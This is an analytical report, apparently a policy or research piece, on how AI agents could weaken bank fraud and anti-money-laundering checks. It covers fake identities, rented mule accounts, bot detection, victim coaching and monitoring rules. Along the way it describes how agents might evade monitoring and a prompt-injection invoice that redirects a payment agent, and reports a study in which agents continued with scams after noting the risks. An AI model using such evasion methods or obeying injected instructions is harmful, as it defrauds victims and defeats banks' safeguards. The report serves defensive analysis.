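Several of the warning signs in the alert concern the application itself. The customer may look much older or younger than their date of birth implies, two of their documents may contradict each other, or their face may appear in an online gallery of AI-generated faces. During a live video check, the customer may use a third-party webcam plugin, or report repeated technical glitches and ask to switch to another channel. FinCEN also lists customers who decline multifactor authentication, and devices or locations that do not fit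 the customer's documents.

Firms often found the fakes when they rechecked the documents from account opening, and in other cases because the account had started to behave suspiciously. By then the account was open and may have received money. The known cases also exclude any fakes that nobody caught.

Some of these signs depend on carelessness. An agent could check that the photograph matches the date of birth before sending the application, just as the bank's software does afterwards. The signs from live checks should last longer because faking video is difficult.

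At least one warning sign has become less useful. FinCEN told firms to look out for customers whose profile or answers seem to contain AI-generated text. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, so many honest applicants presumably use AI to help with their forms.

### Accounts rented from real people

A rented mule account passes the identity check because nothing in the application is false. The document is genuine, the face belongs to the document's owner, and the database has a record of that person. Some account holders know that they are renting to criminals, while others think they have taken a job processing payments. The deception begins later, when somebody else gets the login or starts giving the account holder instructions. Better deepfake detection would not catch these accounts and might make them more valuable to criminals.

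The need to recruit account holders could limit how far an AI-run scam can grow. Each account needs a different person, usually one who lives in the right country and has a clean record with the bank. Banks close the accounts they catch, so the operator has to keep finding replacements. Recruits can also lose their nerve, keep the money or talk to the police.

At the scale of FATF's scenario of AI-managed money mules, 300 accounts might handle $3 million a month, or $10,000 each. A scam ten times as large would need 3,000 account holders unless each account handled more money, and more computing power alone would not supply the other 2,700.

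There are also good reasons to think the limit is weaker than it looks. Recruitment is mostly posting advertisements, answering questions and reassuring nervous people, and AI already does similar work elsewhere in the scam business, as the Poipet network's job advertisements and the dating apps show. An operator might not need to recruit anyone directly, because criminals already trade accounts that other people have opened.

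But persuading someone to risk their own bank account differs from advertising for scam workers, and FATF gives no recruitment figures for its scenario in which AI also recruits the mules. Agents could probably find and persuade willing people more cheaply than human recruiters can, but they would have less effect on how many people are willing or how long an account lasts before the bank closes it. Mule recruitment will therefore probably still limit scams, though less than when people did all the recruiting.

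An operator could avoid recruiting people by opening accounts in invented names. This would be easier against the weaker document checkers in the DHS test and harder against the best liveness tests. Strong identity checks are useful even though rented accounts pass them, because the checks keep the operator dependent on real people.

### Devices, typing and bots

After an account opens, firms can check whether the person using it resembles the person who opened it. A device fingerprint combines details such as the phone model, operating system, browser and network into a profile that the bank can recognise at the next login. Behavioural checks compare how a customer types, swipes and moves through the app with how they did so in earlier sessions. Bot detection looks for signs of software, such as a form filled in instantly or evenly spaced clicks.

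Device and behavioural checks offer the best chance of noticing that a mule has handed over an account, because a new user often brings a new device and different habits. These checks compare current activity with the owner's past activity, so in principle they work whether the new user is a person or an agent. They are weaker when someone else has controlled the account from the first day, because there is no record of the owner's own activity to compare against. There is also no handover to detect if the owner keeps the phone and makes every transfer themselves on someone else's instructions.

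An agent that runs many accounts might also make them resemble one another. FinCEN's alert lists apparent coordination among similar accounts as a reason to investigate further. But FATF cites a warning from Europol, the European Union's police agency, that skilled criminals can already imitate a victim's browser behaviour and copy their login credentials, so a match with a known device is weaker evidence than it used to be.

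Bot detection relies on a different assumption, that honest customers rarely use software to operate their accounts. Until quite recently, this made it sensible to treat automation as a warning sign, whatever the software was doing.

### When honest customers use agents

On 8 September 2026, Meta released Muse, a personal agent that can book, buy and negotiate for its user. Six weeks after the release, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that demand had been high enough for Meta to ask the payment company Stripe to raise credit limits. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots on 29 September and enabled them to pay by card on 13 November.

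In October, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported that banks had detected personal agents working inside customers' accounts and were unhappy about it. This is fairly good evidence that banks can recognise at least some agents, but it doesn't show how many they missed or whether they could have told a customer's agent from a criminal's.

Automation quickly becomes a weaker warning sign as more honest customers use software. Suppose that a bank has a million accounts, that criminals' software runs 1,000 of them, and that the bank can detect automation perfectly. If another 1,000 accounts belong to honest customers who use software, half of the bank's alerts point to a criminal. If 50,000 more honest customers start using agents, fewer than 2% do, even though the bank still detects automation perfectly.

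AI agents also make device fingerprints less reliable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* that Muse gives each user a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a remote server. If Muse logs in to a bank from that machine, the bank may see an unfamiliar device in a data centre, much as it might when a thief uses stolen credentials. A bank could learn to recognise Meta's machines, but it would then know only that the login came through Muse, not whether the customer had asked for it.

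FICO's *How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce* argues that speed is also a less reliable sign of fraud than it used to be, because an authorised agent can legitimately make hundreds of transactions in a few seconds and a person cannot. FICO, which sells fraud-detection software, adds that nobody yet has a baseline for normal agent behaviour. The point about baselines seems stronger for now, because OpenAI's wallet requires a security check for every purchase. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, explains that the user reviews the items and approves the total with a face or fingerprint scan. Nobody can do that hundreds of times in a few seconds. OpenAI expects to let users delegate more over time, so this protection may be temporary.

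Banks and shops will come under pressure to relax their bot detection. OpenAI wants websites to avoid blocking agents by accident, and wants payment and risk systems to recognise legitimate agent purchases. Pogorelec (2026) warned in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* that merchants' fraud filters might still reject those purchases. Steele notes that some retailers ban agents altogether. A ban lets retailers keep treating automation as a warning sign, but it turns away a growing number of paying customers.

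The same difficulty is likely to arise by phone. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse can call customer service on a user's behalf, so a synthetic voice is no longer a clear sign of an impostor. The bank may also use an AI agent to answer calls. Pai and Xian (2026) tested four AI customer-service agents in *FraudBench*, using 107 scenarios in which a simulated caller tried to get an invented bank to do something unsafe. The agents handled between 49% and 65% of the scenarios safely, and money-mule cases were among their most common weaknesses. Each agent attempted each scenario only once, so the percentages are rough. Even so, a bank that relied on such an agent to question suspicious account holders would take a considerable risk.

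Two industry leaders said at an American Banker conference in June 2026 that banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software that acts as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*). Banks can still use automation as one piece of evidence among several. For example, a week-old account that only software has ever used is more suspicious than the account of a long-standing customer whose agent buys groceries.

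### Credentials for agents

If automation is no longer suspicious in itself, banks need a way to recognise legitimate agents. Visa has proposed the Trusted Agent Protocol, Mastercard has proposed Agent Pay, and Google has proposed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). Digital Transactions, a payments trade publication, lists the Visa and Mastercard schemes alongside emerging "know-your-agent" models, named after "know your customer". When Mastercard launched Agent Pay in spring 2025, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported that it might also help to cut fraud.

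The details differ between schemes, but in a full version, a bank or card network that has already verified a customer would issue a digital credential for the customer's agent. The credential would carry a cryptographic signature, which nobody can produce without the issuer's secret key. The credential would also be tied to a spending mandate, a record of what the customer allows the agent to buy, how much it can spend and for how long. When the agent tried to pay, the shop or the bank would check the signature and compare the payment with the mandate. If the teacher had authorised an agent to spend $200 a month on groceries, its attempt to send $20,000 to a stranger would fail.

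*SoK* describes a similar draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, ERC-8004, that would give agents verifiable identities, spending limits and a way to revoke their authority. It would also let programs on the blockchain distinguish an agent's transaction from a person's. As of early 2026, ERC-8004 had seen little use, and AP2 had no widely adopted reference implementation.

A valid credential proves that a particular agent sent the request, that an issuer has linked the agent to a verified customer, and that the payment is within the limits the customer set. The customer may still be dishonest. Someone who rents out a bank account could also authorise an agent for the operator, and every signature would be valid. Errors in the original identity check also carry over, so a bank that has accepted a synthetic identity will issue a valid credential to the agent linked to it.

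Credentials could still make a criminal's work harder. They give investigators a named person to start with, and an issuer that discovers a fraud could revoke an agent's authority everywhere at once. They might also restore some of the value of bot detection, because software without a credential would look suspicious again if most legitimate agents had one. For that to work, nearly all the popular agents would have to present credentials, and banks would have to recognise an agent that presents none and logs in as a person would.

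One simulation suggests that information about agents adds only a little to ordinary fraud detection. In *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity*, Ogunsusi (2026), who works on fraud risk at American Express, added invented agents to artificial payment data and gave each one an identity, a trust level and a spending limit. Ogunsusi measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of frauds that a system catches with the share of its alerts that are correct. Data on customers' past behaviour raised the score from 52.1% to 67.5%, and the information about agents then raised it further to 69.5%.

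The system did catch every payment that exceeded an agent's authority, which is unsurprising because a computer can easily compare a payment with a limit. It also caught every case of "malicious delegation", in which the person behind the agent has bad intentions. That would be impressive on real payments, but Ogunsusi simulated both the agents and the attacks, and real criminals do not already have a low trust score. The system caught only 72% of cases in which someone had taken over a legitimate agent, which may better indicate how hard detection is when the credentials are genuine.

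### What agents' payments cost to check

*Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, September 2026) tested more directly how much identity information helps a fraud detector. The benchmark covers 20 types of fraud involving agents that spend money. In six of them, the seller is who it claims to be but still cheats, for instance by charging more than the quoted price or inventing a fee. The payments are artificial but based on 1,647 real services and 1,068 real settlements. Srivastava and Paul have an interest in the subject, since both work at Gordon AI and the main detector they tested is their own.

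The detector was set to send no more than about 10% of legitimate activity for review. It caught every case in which an agent's claimed identity differed from its verified one, which required only a simple comparison. It did no better than chance on eight of the 20 types of case, and four of those eight involved a genuine seller. It flagged only 3% of overcharging cases, compared with 6.5% of legitimate sessions. Legitimate prices also change, so a rule strict enough to catch most overcharging would have blocked roughly a fifth of legitimate purchases. With only about 30 cases of each type, the individual percentages are uncertain by up to 19 points either way.

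In these cases the agent's owner is the victim, whereas in a scam like the teacher's the agent works for the criminal. Identity checks have the same limit in both, because a dishonest person who gives their real name has not lied to the bank about who they are.

The median payment in the benchmark's real data was $0.007. Srivastava and Paul assumed that having a person review a payment costs $1, or 143 times the median payment. At that price, running the detector would cost about seven times the total value of the payments it protected. Even at 10 cents a review, it would cost more than the payments were worth.

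The $1 figure is an assumption, and the median comes from a narrow market. The payments were for small automated services and came from six agents, one of which made 81.6% of them. The problem also disappears quickly as payments get larger. Srivastava and Paul estimate that checking breaks even at a median payment of about five cents, and that above 50 cents the economics resemble those of ordinary fraud control.

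A scam like the teacher's is far above that threshold. Moving her $20,000 would take almost 2.9 million payments of $0.007, and a bank can easily afford to have someone spend an hour reviewing a single $20,000 transfer. For very small payments, Srivastava and Paul suggest reviewing the agent instead of the payment, once enough evidence has built up to justify the cost. The reviewer could then judge the agent's whole history, though a new agent would not have one.

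## Do checks on the victim's payment depend on a human scammer?

Checks on the victim's payment mostly don't depend on a human scammer, because the bank is watching its own customer, who is still a person when the scammer is software. The most vulnerable check is the bank's conversation with the customer. Scammers already coach victims on what to tell the bank, and AI agents could coach all their victims at once.

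### What the victim's bank checks

When the teacher enters her $20,000 transfer, software at her bank compares it with her earlier payments. A new payee, an unusually large amount or a first purchase of crypto raises the risk score. None of these checks requires information about who or what has been talking to her. *Combating romance fraud* (2025), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, gives an example. A customer tried to make five payments to the same new payee in one day. The amounts were fairly low, but the bank's software paused the last two payments for staff to review, which prevented further losses.

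UK banks also check the payee's name through a service called Confirmation of Payee. It can expose a scammer who poses as the customer's solicitor, because the mule account is usually in somebody else's name. It helps much less when the victim intends to pay the person named on the account.

If a payment still looks risky, the bank may ask what it is for and tailor its warning to the type of scam it suspects.

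The bank can also hold the payment. UK banks normally have to complete a transfer by the end of the next business day. Since October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have let them wait until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order. They can do this only if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer and need the time to contact the customer or a third party, such as the police. The bank must tell the customer about the delay and pay any interest or charges that result.

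A hold works if the victim has second thoughts, a relative steps in or the bank learns more about the payee. An agent could go on reassuring the victim for all four days, but so could human scammers working in shifts. There seem to be no published figures on how often banks use this power or how many customers cancel during a hold, so the case for holds rests mainly on reasoning rather than data.

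### How well the checks work

Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports figures from UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body. In the first half of 2026, customers lost £316 million to authorised push payment fraud in 138,345 cases. That was 22% more money and 25% more cases than a year earlier. Banks returned £205.7 million, or 65% of the losses.

The industry also prevented £810.5 million of fraud involving unauthorised payments, such as purchases with stolen card details. UK Finance gives no equivalent figure for payments that victims make themselves, so the share that banks stop is unclear.

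UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) shows that losses fell in 2025 for scams that divert a payment meant for a genuine payee, such as a supplier or the customer's own bank. These scams caused just under a quarter of losses, down from over half in 2020. Losses from scams in which the intended payee is a fraudster, such as investment and romance scams, rose 35% to £437 million.

This pattern fits what the checks can do. A name check or a warning can expose a diverted payment because the victim has a real payee in mind. A victim who trusts a fake investment adviser will probably dismiss the warning. UK Finance also says these scams often begin with small payments that look normal. But criminals may also have switched to investment scams because those scams pay better, so the checks may not explain all of the fall in diverted payments.

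Bank staff can sometimes stop a payment when an on-screen warning has not. Under a scheme called the Banking Protocol, branch staff who suspect that a customer is being scammed call the police while the customer is still there. UK Finance says the scheme led to 12,034 emergency calls in 2025 and saved £58.8 million, equal to about a tenth of that year's authorised fraud losses. The full £58.8 million was saved only if the customers would otherwise have lost it. Firms told the FCA that some victims remain under the scammer's influence even after a police visit.

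The FCA's review, the closest look at what happens when these checks fail, covered 60 confirmed romance frauds at six firms. It included only cases in which the victim had lost money, so it cannot show how often the checks succeed. Some failures were basic. One customer made 403 payments in a year and lost more than £72,000 without the firm noticing the pattern. Another told staff that a "partner" in the military could accept only cryptocurrency sent to Iraq, and showed them screenshots of the conversation. Staff intervened four times without recognising the fraud. Better software and training could have helped in both cases, whether a human or an AI agent was running the scam.

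### Refunds as an incentive

Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to refund most people, small businesses and charities that fall for authorised push payment fraud, up to £85,000 a claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, which gives both a reason to prevent scams whether or not the scammer is human.

The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) hired the consultancy Frontier Economics to find out whether the rule had worked. The resulting *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) estimates that the monthly value of scams sent through Faster Payments, the main UK system for instant transfers, was about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, equivalent to £73 million a year. The biggest falls were at firms that previously had the highest fraud rates, which suggests that the rule was at least partly responsible. However, the rule applied to every firm at once,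 so there was no unaffected group for comparison.

UK Finance, by contrast, reported that losses rose 19% in 2025. Much of the disagreement arises because Frontier Economics counts a scam when it happens, while UK Finance counts it when the bank closes the claim, which may be much later. Frontier Economics says the two datasets agree if it counts by claim date and leaves out investment scams. UK Finance responded that transaction dates alone give "an incomplete picture of fraud".

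Both have a point, but the evaluation is least informative about scams like the teacher's. Frontier Economics collected its data in December 2025, before many victims of long-running scams had come forward, and says it cannot judge the rule's effect on those scams. Late claims also explain the further rise in early 2026 less convincingly, because the rule had by then been in force for more than a year.

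The refund rate depends on what the figures include. PSR (2026) reports that firms returned 88% of the money in eligible claims in the 18 months to March 2026, and rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care. UK Finance's lower figure of 65% includes international payments and larger businesses. The rule also excludes payments to crypto exchanges and most transfers between a customer's own accounts, so a British victim who bought crypto in her own name and then sent it to a scammer could get nothing back under the rule.

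### When scammers coach the victim

A bank's questions work only if the customer answers them honestly. In 42% of the 60 cases the FCA reviewed, victims gave misleading explanations, often under the scammer's influence. Some claimed to have met the scammer in person, and one supplied fabricated documents. With a sample this small, the true rate for cases like these could plausibly be roughly 30% to 54%. The rate among all victims is probably lower, because the review left out anyone whose honest answers had helped the bank stop the scam.

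Coaching a victim takes skill and attention, which human scam operations have to ration. An agent could give every victim the same attention at any hour. Agents can already keep up a deceptive conversation, so it is reasonable to infer that one could also coach a victim through a call from their bank, but no published experiment appears to have tested this.

A bank's questions would still stop some scams even if AI agents coached every victim. Suppose, using invented figures, that a bank questions 100 victims, 40 of whom have been coached. If its questions stop 60% of the scams on uncoached victims and 20% of those on coached victims, they stop 44 scams. If agents coached all 100 victims, the questions would stop 20. How much protection is lost depends on how well staff can still help a victim who arrives with a prepared story.

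The FCA found staff who did this well. They asked for documents, searched for other uses of the scammer's photographs and showed victims accounts of similar scams. One firm called a victim 11 times over six weeks.

The evidence in the account is also harder to hide by coaching the victim. In a quarter of the FCA's cases, scammers had pressed victims to raise money by taking out loans, borrowing from friends and family or selling assets. A victim can lie about the purpose of a loan, but the bank still sees the loan arrive and the money leave. Other firms may also have linked the payee to earlier frauds. A bank that gives this evidence more weight than the customer's explanation should be less vulnerable to coaching, although it will also hold up more legitimate payments.

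Scammers have a cost advantage because an agent's messages cost very little, while 11 calls from a trained employee are expensive. Banks could automate their side too, but the early signs are poor. One firm in the FCA's review relied heavily on standard chat scripts, and nearly all of its cases turned out badly. The AI customer-service agents tested in FraudBench would not yet reliably replace staff either.

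### What victims report, and when

A victim's report can reveal a scam that every automated check missed, and can lead the bank to the mule account and to other customers who have paid it. It does not require the scammer to make a mistake, but the victim has to realise what has happened and be willing to say so.

Many victims are not willing to report fraud. The Crime Survey for England and Wales has found that victims report fewer than one in seven frauds to the police or the national reporting service. That figure covers all types of fraud, and victims may tell their bank but not the police. The FCA says shame and stigma often keep victims of romance fraud silent.

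Bank data also misses some scams that victims do report. According to the FCA, reported romance fraud losses exceeded £106 million in the year to March 2025, while UK Finance's members recorded £39.2 million in calendar year 2025. The periods and definitions differ, but the FCA found that some investigators had left out cash withdrawals, card payments and gift cards.

Victims also report scams late. UK Finance says victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realise what has happened, by which time the bank has little chance of recalling the money. Victims have only 13 months from the payment to claim a refund under the mandatory rule. Agents might delay discovery further because they can keep a victim reassured after the last payment with little effort, while a human team has more reason to move on.

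Agents could also make it profitable to take small amounts from many people. UK Finance's figures for 2025 show how much losses already vary:

| Scam | Cases | Average loss per case | Payments per case | Share of losses returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 175,809 | £671 | 1.5 | 78% |
| Advance fee | 24,080 | £2,425 | 3.5 | 60% |
| Romance | 6,335 | £6,190 | 9.7 | 67% |
| Investment | 14,893 | £14,870 | 3.8 | 48% |

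To take £1 million, a scammer would need about 67 victims at the average investment loss, or 1,490 at the average purchase loss. The smaller payments are less likely to look unusual, and it would cost a bank more to phone 1,490 customers than 67.

But more victims can also mean more reports. If one victim in ten tells their bank promptly, the investment scam produces about seven reports and the purchase scam about 149. The purchase scam would produce fewer reports than the investment scam only if its reporting rate fell below about one in 220. Its reports would be spread across many banks, though, and would help only if somebody connected them.

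Victims have less reason to report very small losses. UK banks may deduct up to £100 from each refund, so a victim of Squire's $70 furniture scam could get nothing back.

There is some sign of a shift towards smaller scams. Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026) covers payments that customers start through another company's app or website. It reports more frequent but smaller frauds in early 2026, with an average loss of £676. But the average loss across all authorised push payment fraud barely changed, from about £2,320 in 2025 to £2,280 in the first half of 2026. If agents are already running large numbers of tiny scams, they have not yet lowered that average much.

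### When the payer is also an agent

All these checks assume that the payer is a person. That will be true less often as customers let AI agents shop and pay bills for them, and a scammer may then need to deceive only the agent.

*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily scam websites could deceive AI agents. The researchers rebuilt 363 scam websites, most of them based on sites that victims or authorities had reported, and gave agents ordinary tasks on them, such as booking a rental. A warning sign always appeared before the agent could pay or hand over information. If the agent went ahead anyway, the researchers counted it as deceived.

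Across six models, the rate at which agents were deceived ranged from 11% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 35% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The agents went ahead in 28% of scams that asked for a payment, but in only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a crypto wallet. In 45% of the cases where they were deceived, the agents mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. One agent noted that an investment plan promised a total return of 8,000% after 450 days, then clicked to continue. Agents that expressed concern usually cited the user's request as the reason for going ahead.

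When asked whether a site was legitimate, the agents identified 97% of the scams. In tests on three of the models, when the user's request included a one-sentence warning that some websites may be scams, the deception rate fell by 24 percentage points and the completion rate for legitimate tasks fell by three points.

That is a large effect for one sentence, and it suggests that warnings may work better on agents than on people in love with a scammer. However, the warning came from the agent's own user. A bank's warning would reach the agent as text on a web page, which it might give less weight.

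The experiment does not show that agents are easier to fool than people, because no people were tested. Wu and colleagues had to add the warning sign themselves on about half of the scam sites, so real scams may be harder to spot. But several of the models were small, cheap versions, and their makers' best models might do better.

A hold or a warning could still help if it reached the agent's owner, but it would be less useful if the agent handled it alone. After the main warning sign appeared, deceived agents typically took only two more actions before the final step. They opened a page such as the site's terms or reviews in just 13 of the 492 cases of deception. A bank might therefore do better to contact the owner than to give the agent more time, though nobody has tested this on real payments.

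The law is also unclear about who should bear the loss. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published in December 2026 by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank, argues that UK payment rules presume a human decision-maker. It gives the example of a small business whose agent pays routine invoices of less than £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to use new bank details, a technique called prompt injection, and the agent does so. The owner has not approved the payment or seen anything suspicious.

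UK law offers the business two ways to get its money back, but neither clearly applies. Banks must refund unauthorised payments, but customers can consent to payments in advance, so the bank could argue that the owner authorised this one by giving the agent the job. The refund rule for authorised push payment fraud applies when a fraudster has deceived "a consumer", which includes very small businesses. The rule does not specify what happens when the fraudster deceives only the consumer's software.

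RUSI's argument is most persuasive when the agent pays without asking. If a person approves each purchase, as OpenAI's wallet currently requires, a fraudster still has to deceive a human payer. More precise instructions would also help, such as permission to pay only known suppliers using verified bank details, rather than any invoice that arrives. A spending mandate could record what the owner permitted, and the bank and the customer could then check a disputed payment against it. The rules would still need to specify who bears the loss when an agent is deceived while acting within its mandate.

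The PSR planned to open a formal consultation on the refund rules in December 2026, according to the law-firm blog Regulation Tomorrow (2026). In July, the PSR had not decided what the consultation would cover.

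## Which transaction monitoring rules assume a human criminal?

Several common monitoring rules flag haste, repetition or carelessness, which AI agents could avoid more easily than people can. Agents that moved money as fast as possible would set off some rules more often than people do. Agents that moved money slowly and varied their payments would set off fewer rules, but they would need more accounts to move the same amount. Nobody appears to have measured either effect on real payments, so the evidence comes from how the rules work and from experiments with past or simulated data.

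### From payment to decision

The mule account in the teacher's scam might belong to a shop worker who has rented out his login. His bank keeps a customer profile, based on what he said when he opened the account and how he has used it since. He earns about $2,000 a month, pays rent and has never received more than $3,000 at once.

The teacher's $20,000 arrives in the account, and an hour later most of it goes to a crypto exchange. The bank's software checks the account against rules, which are fixed conditions such as a large deposit followed within a day by a withdrawal of nearly the same amount. The bank may also use a machine-learning model to score how closely the account resembles past cases. The software raises an alert if the account meets a rule's condition or its score is high enough.

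An analyst then compares the payments with the profile and may ask the customer where the money came from. If the answer is convincing, the analyst closes the alert as a false positive. Otherwise, the analyst escalates the case, which can lead to a suspicious activity report. A mule, like a coached victim, can have a cover story ready, and an AI agent could write it.

The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), a group of US banking regulators, publishes the manual that bank examiners follow. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* (BSA stands for Bank Secrecy Act) lists five linked parts of a monitoring system, starting with the alert. A breakdown in any of them can affect reporting. Alerts can come from software or from bank staff who refer a customer whose behaviour worries them.

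### Four patterns that banks look for

Banks keep their exact settings secret, but regulators publish the general patterns. The table lists four common patterns and the likely effect of agents on each. These effects are inferred, because no published study seems to have measured them.

| Pattern | If agents move money quickly | If agents are patient and vary their payments |
|---|---|---|
| Amounts just under a reporting threshold | Unchanged | Weaker |
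| Money that arrives and soon leaves | Stronger | Weaker |
| Sudden activity in a quiet account | Stronger | Weaker |
| Many senders paying one account | Stronger if there are more victims | Weaker only if there are more accounts |

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so some criminals split their cash into smaller deposits. This practice, known as structuring, tends to produce clusters of similar amounts. The FFIEC tells examiners to look for cash deposits at or just under $10,000, and for transfers in large round sums. For money orders and similar documents, it also mentions consecutive serial numbers and matching handwriting. An AI agent has no handwriting and can vary amounts without extra effort, so these signs depend heavily on the criminal being human.

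Losing them may matter little in a scam like the teacher's. The $10,000 threshold applies to cash, and her money arrives by bank transfer. A bank can also add up an account's payments over a month, and varying the amounts does not change the total.

Rules about speed should hold up better. FFIEC describes an account that receives many small transfers and almost immediately wires most of the money elsewhere. Human launderers hurry because a bank may freeze the funds, and agents could act within seconds at any hour. That would make the pattern more obvious, though an alert is of limited use once the money has gone. A speed rule also makes laundering riskier for an agent that waits to avoid triggering it, because the teacher or a relative might raise the alarm while the money is still in the mule account.

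Rules about quiet accounts look for a change in behaviour. *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* (Ahmad and Deodhar, 2026) describes a typical mule account, which is quiet for a while, receives a burst of money, sends out a matching burst, and then goes silent. A person would find it tedious to make an account look regularly used for months, but an agent could do it for hundreds of accounts at once.

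This rule had a weakness even before AI agents, because a rented account usually shows its owner's ordinary activity. In the Indian bank data that Ahmad and Deodhar studied, the median mule account had 1,196 recorded transactions by the day before the bank flagged it. Many of these mules were probably established customers, although a very busy account could reach that number in months.

An account that collects money from many scam victims tends to have many senders, but so do the accounts of landlords, sports clubs and small shops. *AMLgentex* (Östman, Callisen and colleagues, 2025), a money laundering simulator built with staff from two Swedish banks, includes this pattern among both its normal and its criminal ones. AI agents that deceived more people would strengthen this pattern unless they also spread the payments over more accounts.

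Kurshan, Mehta and colleagues (2024) report in *AI versus AI in Financial Crimes & Detection* that laundering services already split higher-paying clients' money into smaller amounts and spread it over a larger network of mules. Agents could make such a network cheaper to run.

Accounts run by a single system may also resemble one another in their payments. They might forward deposits after similar delays, or all stop making payments when the software fails. Separate human launderers would be unlikely to match each other this way by chance. An operator could randomize the timing, but would find it harder to vary the final destination, because the money eventually has to reach the operator.

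### Imitating an ordinary customer

A more ambitious launderer could try to make transfers of scam money look like ordinary payments. FATF warns that criminals might train machine-learning models on large sets of customer transactions, then generate payments that statistically resemble wages or trade payments. FATF presents this as a future risk and cites no case. Research on criminals who adapt to detection suggests more generally that monitoring becomes less accurate when they change their behaviour and the bank doesn't update its models.

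Imitation limits how much money each account can receive. The shop worker cannot receive $20,000 and still look like someone who earns $2,000 a month. If each of the 300 mule accounts in the example based on FATF's scenario could take only $1,000 a month instead of $10,000, the operator would need 3,000 accounts to move the same sum.

Launderers also have to guess how close an imitation needs to be. Östman and colleagues argue that criminals would gain little from practising on simulated data, because they cannot see a bank's risk thresholds or how it labels past cases. Their argument is less reassuring if criminals obtain real bank data, and FATF's warning covers both legally and illegally obtained data.

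### Why most alerts are wrong

Mule accounts are rare, so even fairly accurate monitoring produces mostly false alerts. Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are mules, and its monitoring catches 80% of the mules and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts. That would give 800 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones, so about 7% of the alerts would be correct. The table shows what happens if either rate gets worse.

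| Mules caught | Other accounts wrongly flagged | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| 40% | 1% | 400 | 9,990 | 3.8% |
| 80% | 2% | 800 | 19,980 | 3.8% |

If agents halved the detection rate, the bank would miss another 400 mules, but the number of alerts would fall by less than 4%, from 10,790 to 10,390. Analysts would find one mule in every 26 alerts instead of one in every 13 or 14, and a manager could easily mistake that for a fall in crime. The bank might not discover the missed accounts until victims reported them.

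As with bot detection, honest customers' agents could also make alerts less reliable. If their purchases doubled the share of legitimate accounts that the bank wrongly flagged, the chance that an alert was correct would fall as much as if the bank had instead detected half as many scam accounts. The bank would also have almost twice as many alerts to review.

In the first case in the table, 93% of alerts are wrong, which is close to what banks report. Östman and colleagues cite figures of 90% to 98% for rule-based systems, though these come from consultants' reports published in 2010 and 2020. People often call this number the "false positive rate", but statisticians use that term for the share of legitimate accounts wrongly flagged, which is only 1% in the same example. A claim that new software has a low false positive rate therefore means little until the seller says which number it is.

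### What machine learning adds

A rule tests for a condition that somebody chose in advance, while a machine-learning model learns from past cases which combinations of features tend to accompany crime. One long-established type of model builds hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones. Its inputs are summary figures for each account, such as the number of payees and the average payment.

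Network models also use the connections between accounts. They represent accounts, customers, payees and addresses as points on a graph and link those that are related. The models pass information along these links, so an account's score depends partly on the points around it. Two accounts that have never paid each other may look suspicious if both keep paying the same third party.

Ahmad and Deodhar, of the technology consultancy Quantiphi, compared the two approaches on five years of Indian retail-banking data. They tested the models on 14,110 accounts not used in training, including 373 confirmed mules. Their network model found 337 of the mules (90%) and wrongly flagged 68 of the other accounts (0.5%). Three tree-based models each found between 222 and 236 mules.

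In the study, 83% of the network model's alerts were correct, compared with 7% in the earlier example, mainly because mules made up 2.6% of the accounts instead of 0.1%. At the same error rates, a bank with one mule in every 1,000 accounts would get about 900 correct alerts and 4,950 false ones per million accounts. About 15% of its alerts would be correct, still about twice the share in the example.

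Of the 100 accounts that each model ranked riskiest, 99 were mules for the best tree-based model and 92 for the network model. The network model did better over the top 500 accounts, of which 68% were mules, compared with 56% for the tree-based models. A small team that can review only 100 cases a day might therefore do better with a simpler tree-based model.

If AI agents make mule accounts look more ordinary, more of these accounts will end up in the middle of the list, where information about connections seems to help most. Shared addresses and postcodes can expose mules recruited from one neighbourhood, but an agent that recruits online has no reason to choose neighbours, so these connections would become less useful. Shared payees should remain useful for longer.

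Ahmad and Deodhar think the network model did better because it could use connections and the order of events, but they did not test the two factors separately. Letting the model use more of the activity around each account improved its performance by about as much as the gap between the two approaches. How a bank builds its network model may therefore matter as much as whether it has one.

The results also look better than they should because the models could use each mule's history up to the day before the bank finished its investigation. By then, the scam money had probably left the account. The test shows that the models can recognise a mule account, but not that they can do so in time to save the teacher's $20,000.

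Ahmad and Deodhar also divided the accounts at random instead of training the models on earlier years and testing them on later ones, so the models were never tested on tactics that appeared after their training. Even without new tactics, a second network model found only 79% of mules, despite ranking accounts better overall, because its alert threshold did not carry over well from one random group to the next. A change in criminals' behaviour would probably make such thresholds less reliable still.

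### Simulated criminals and missing labels

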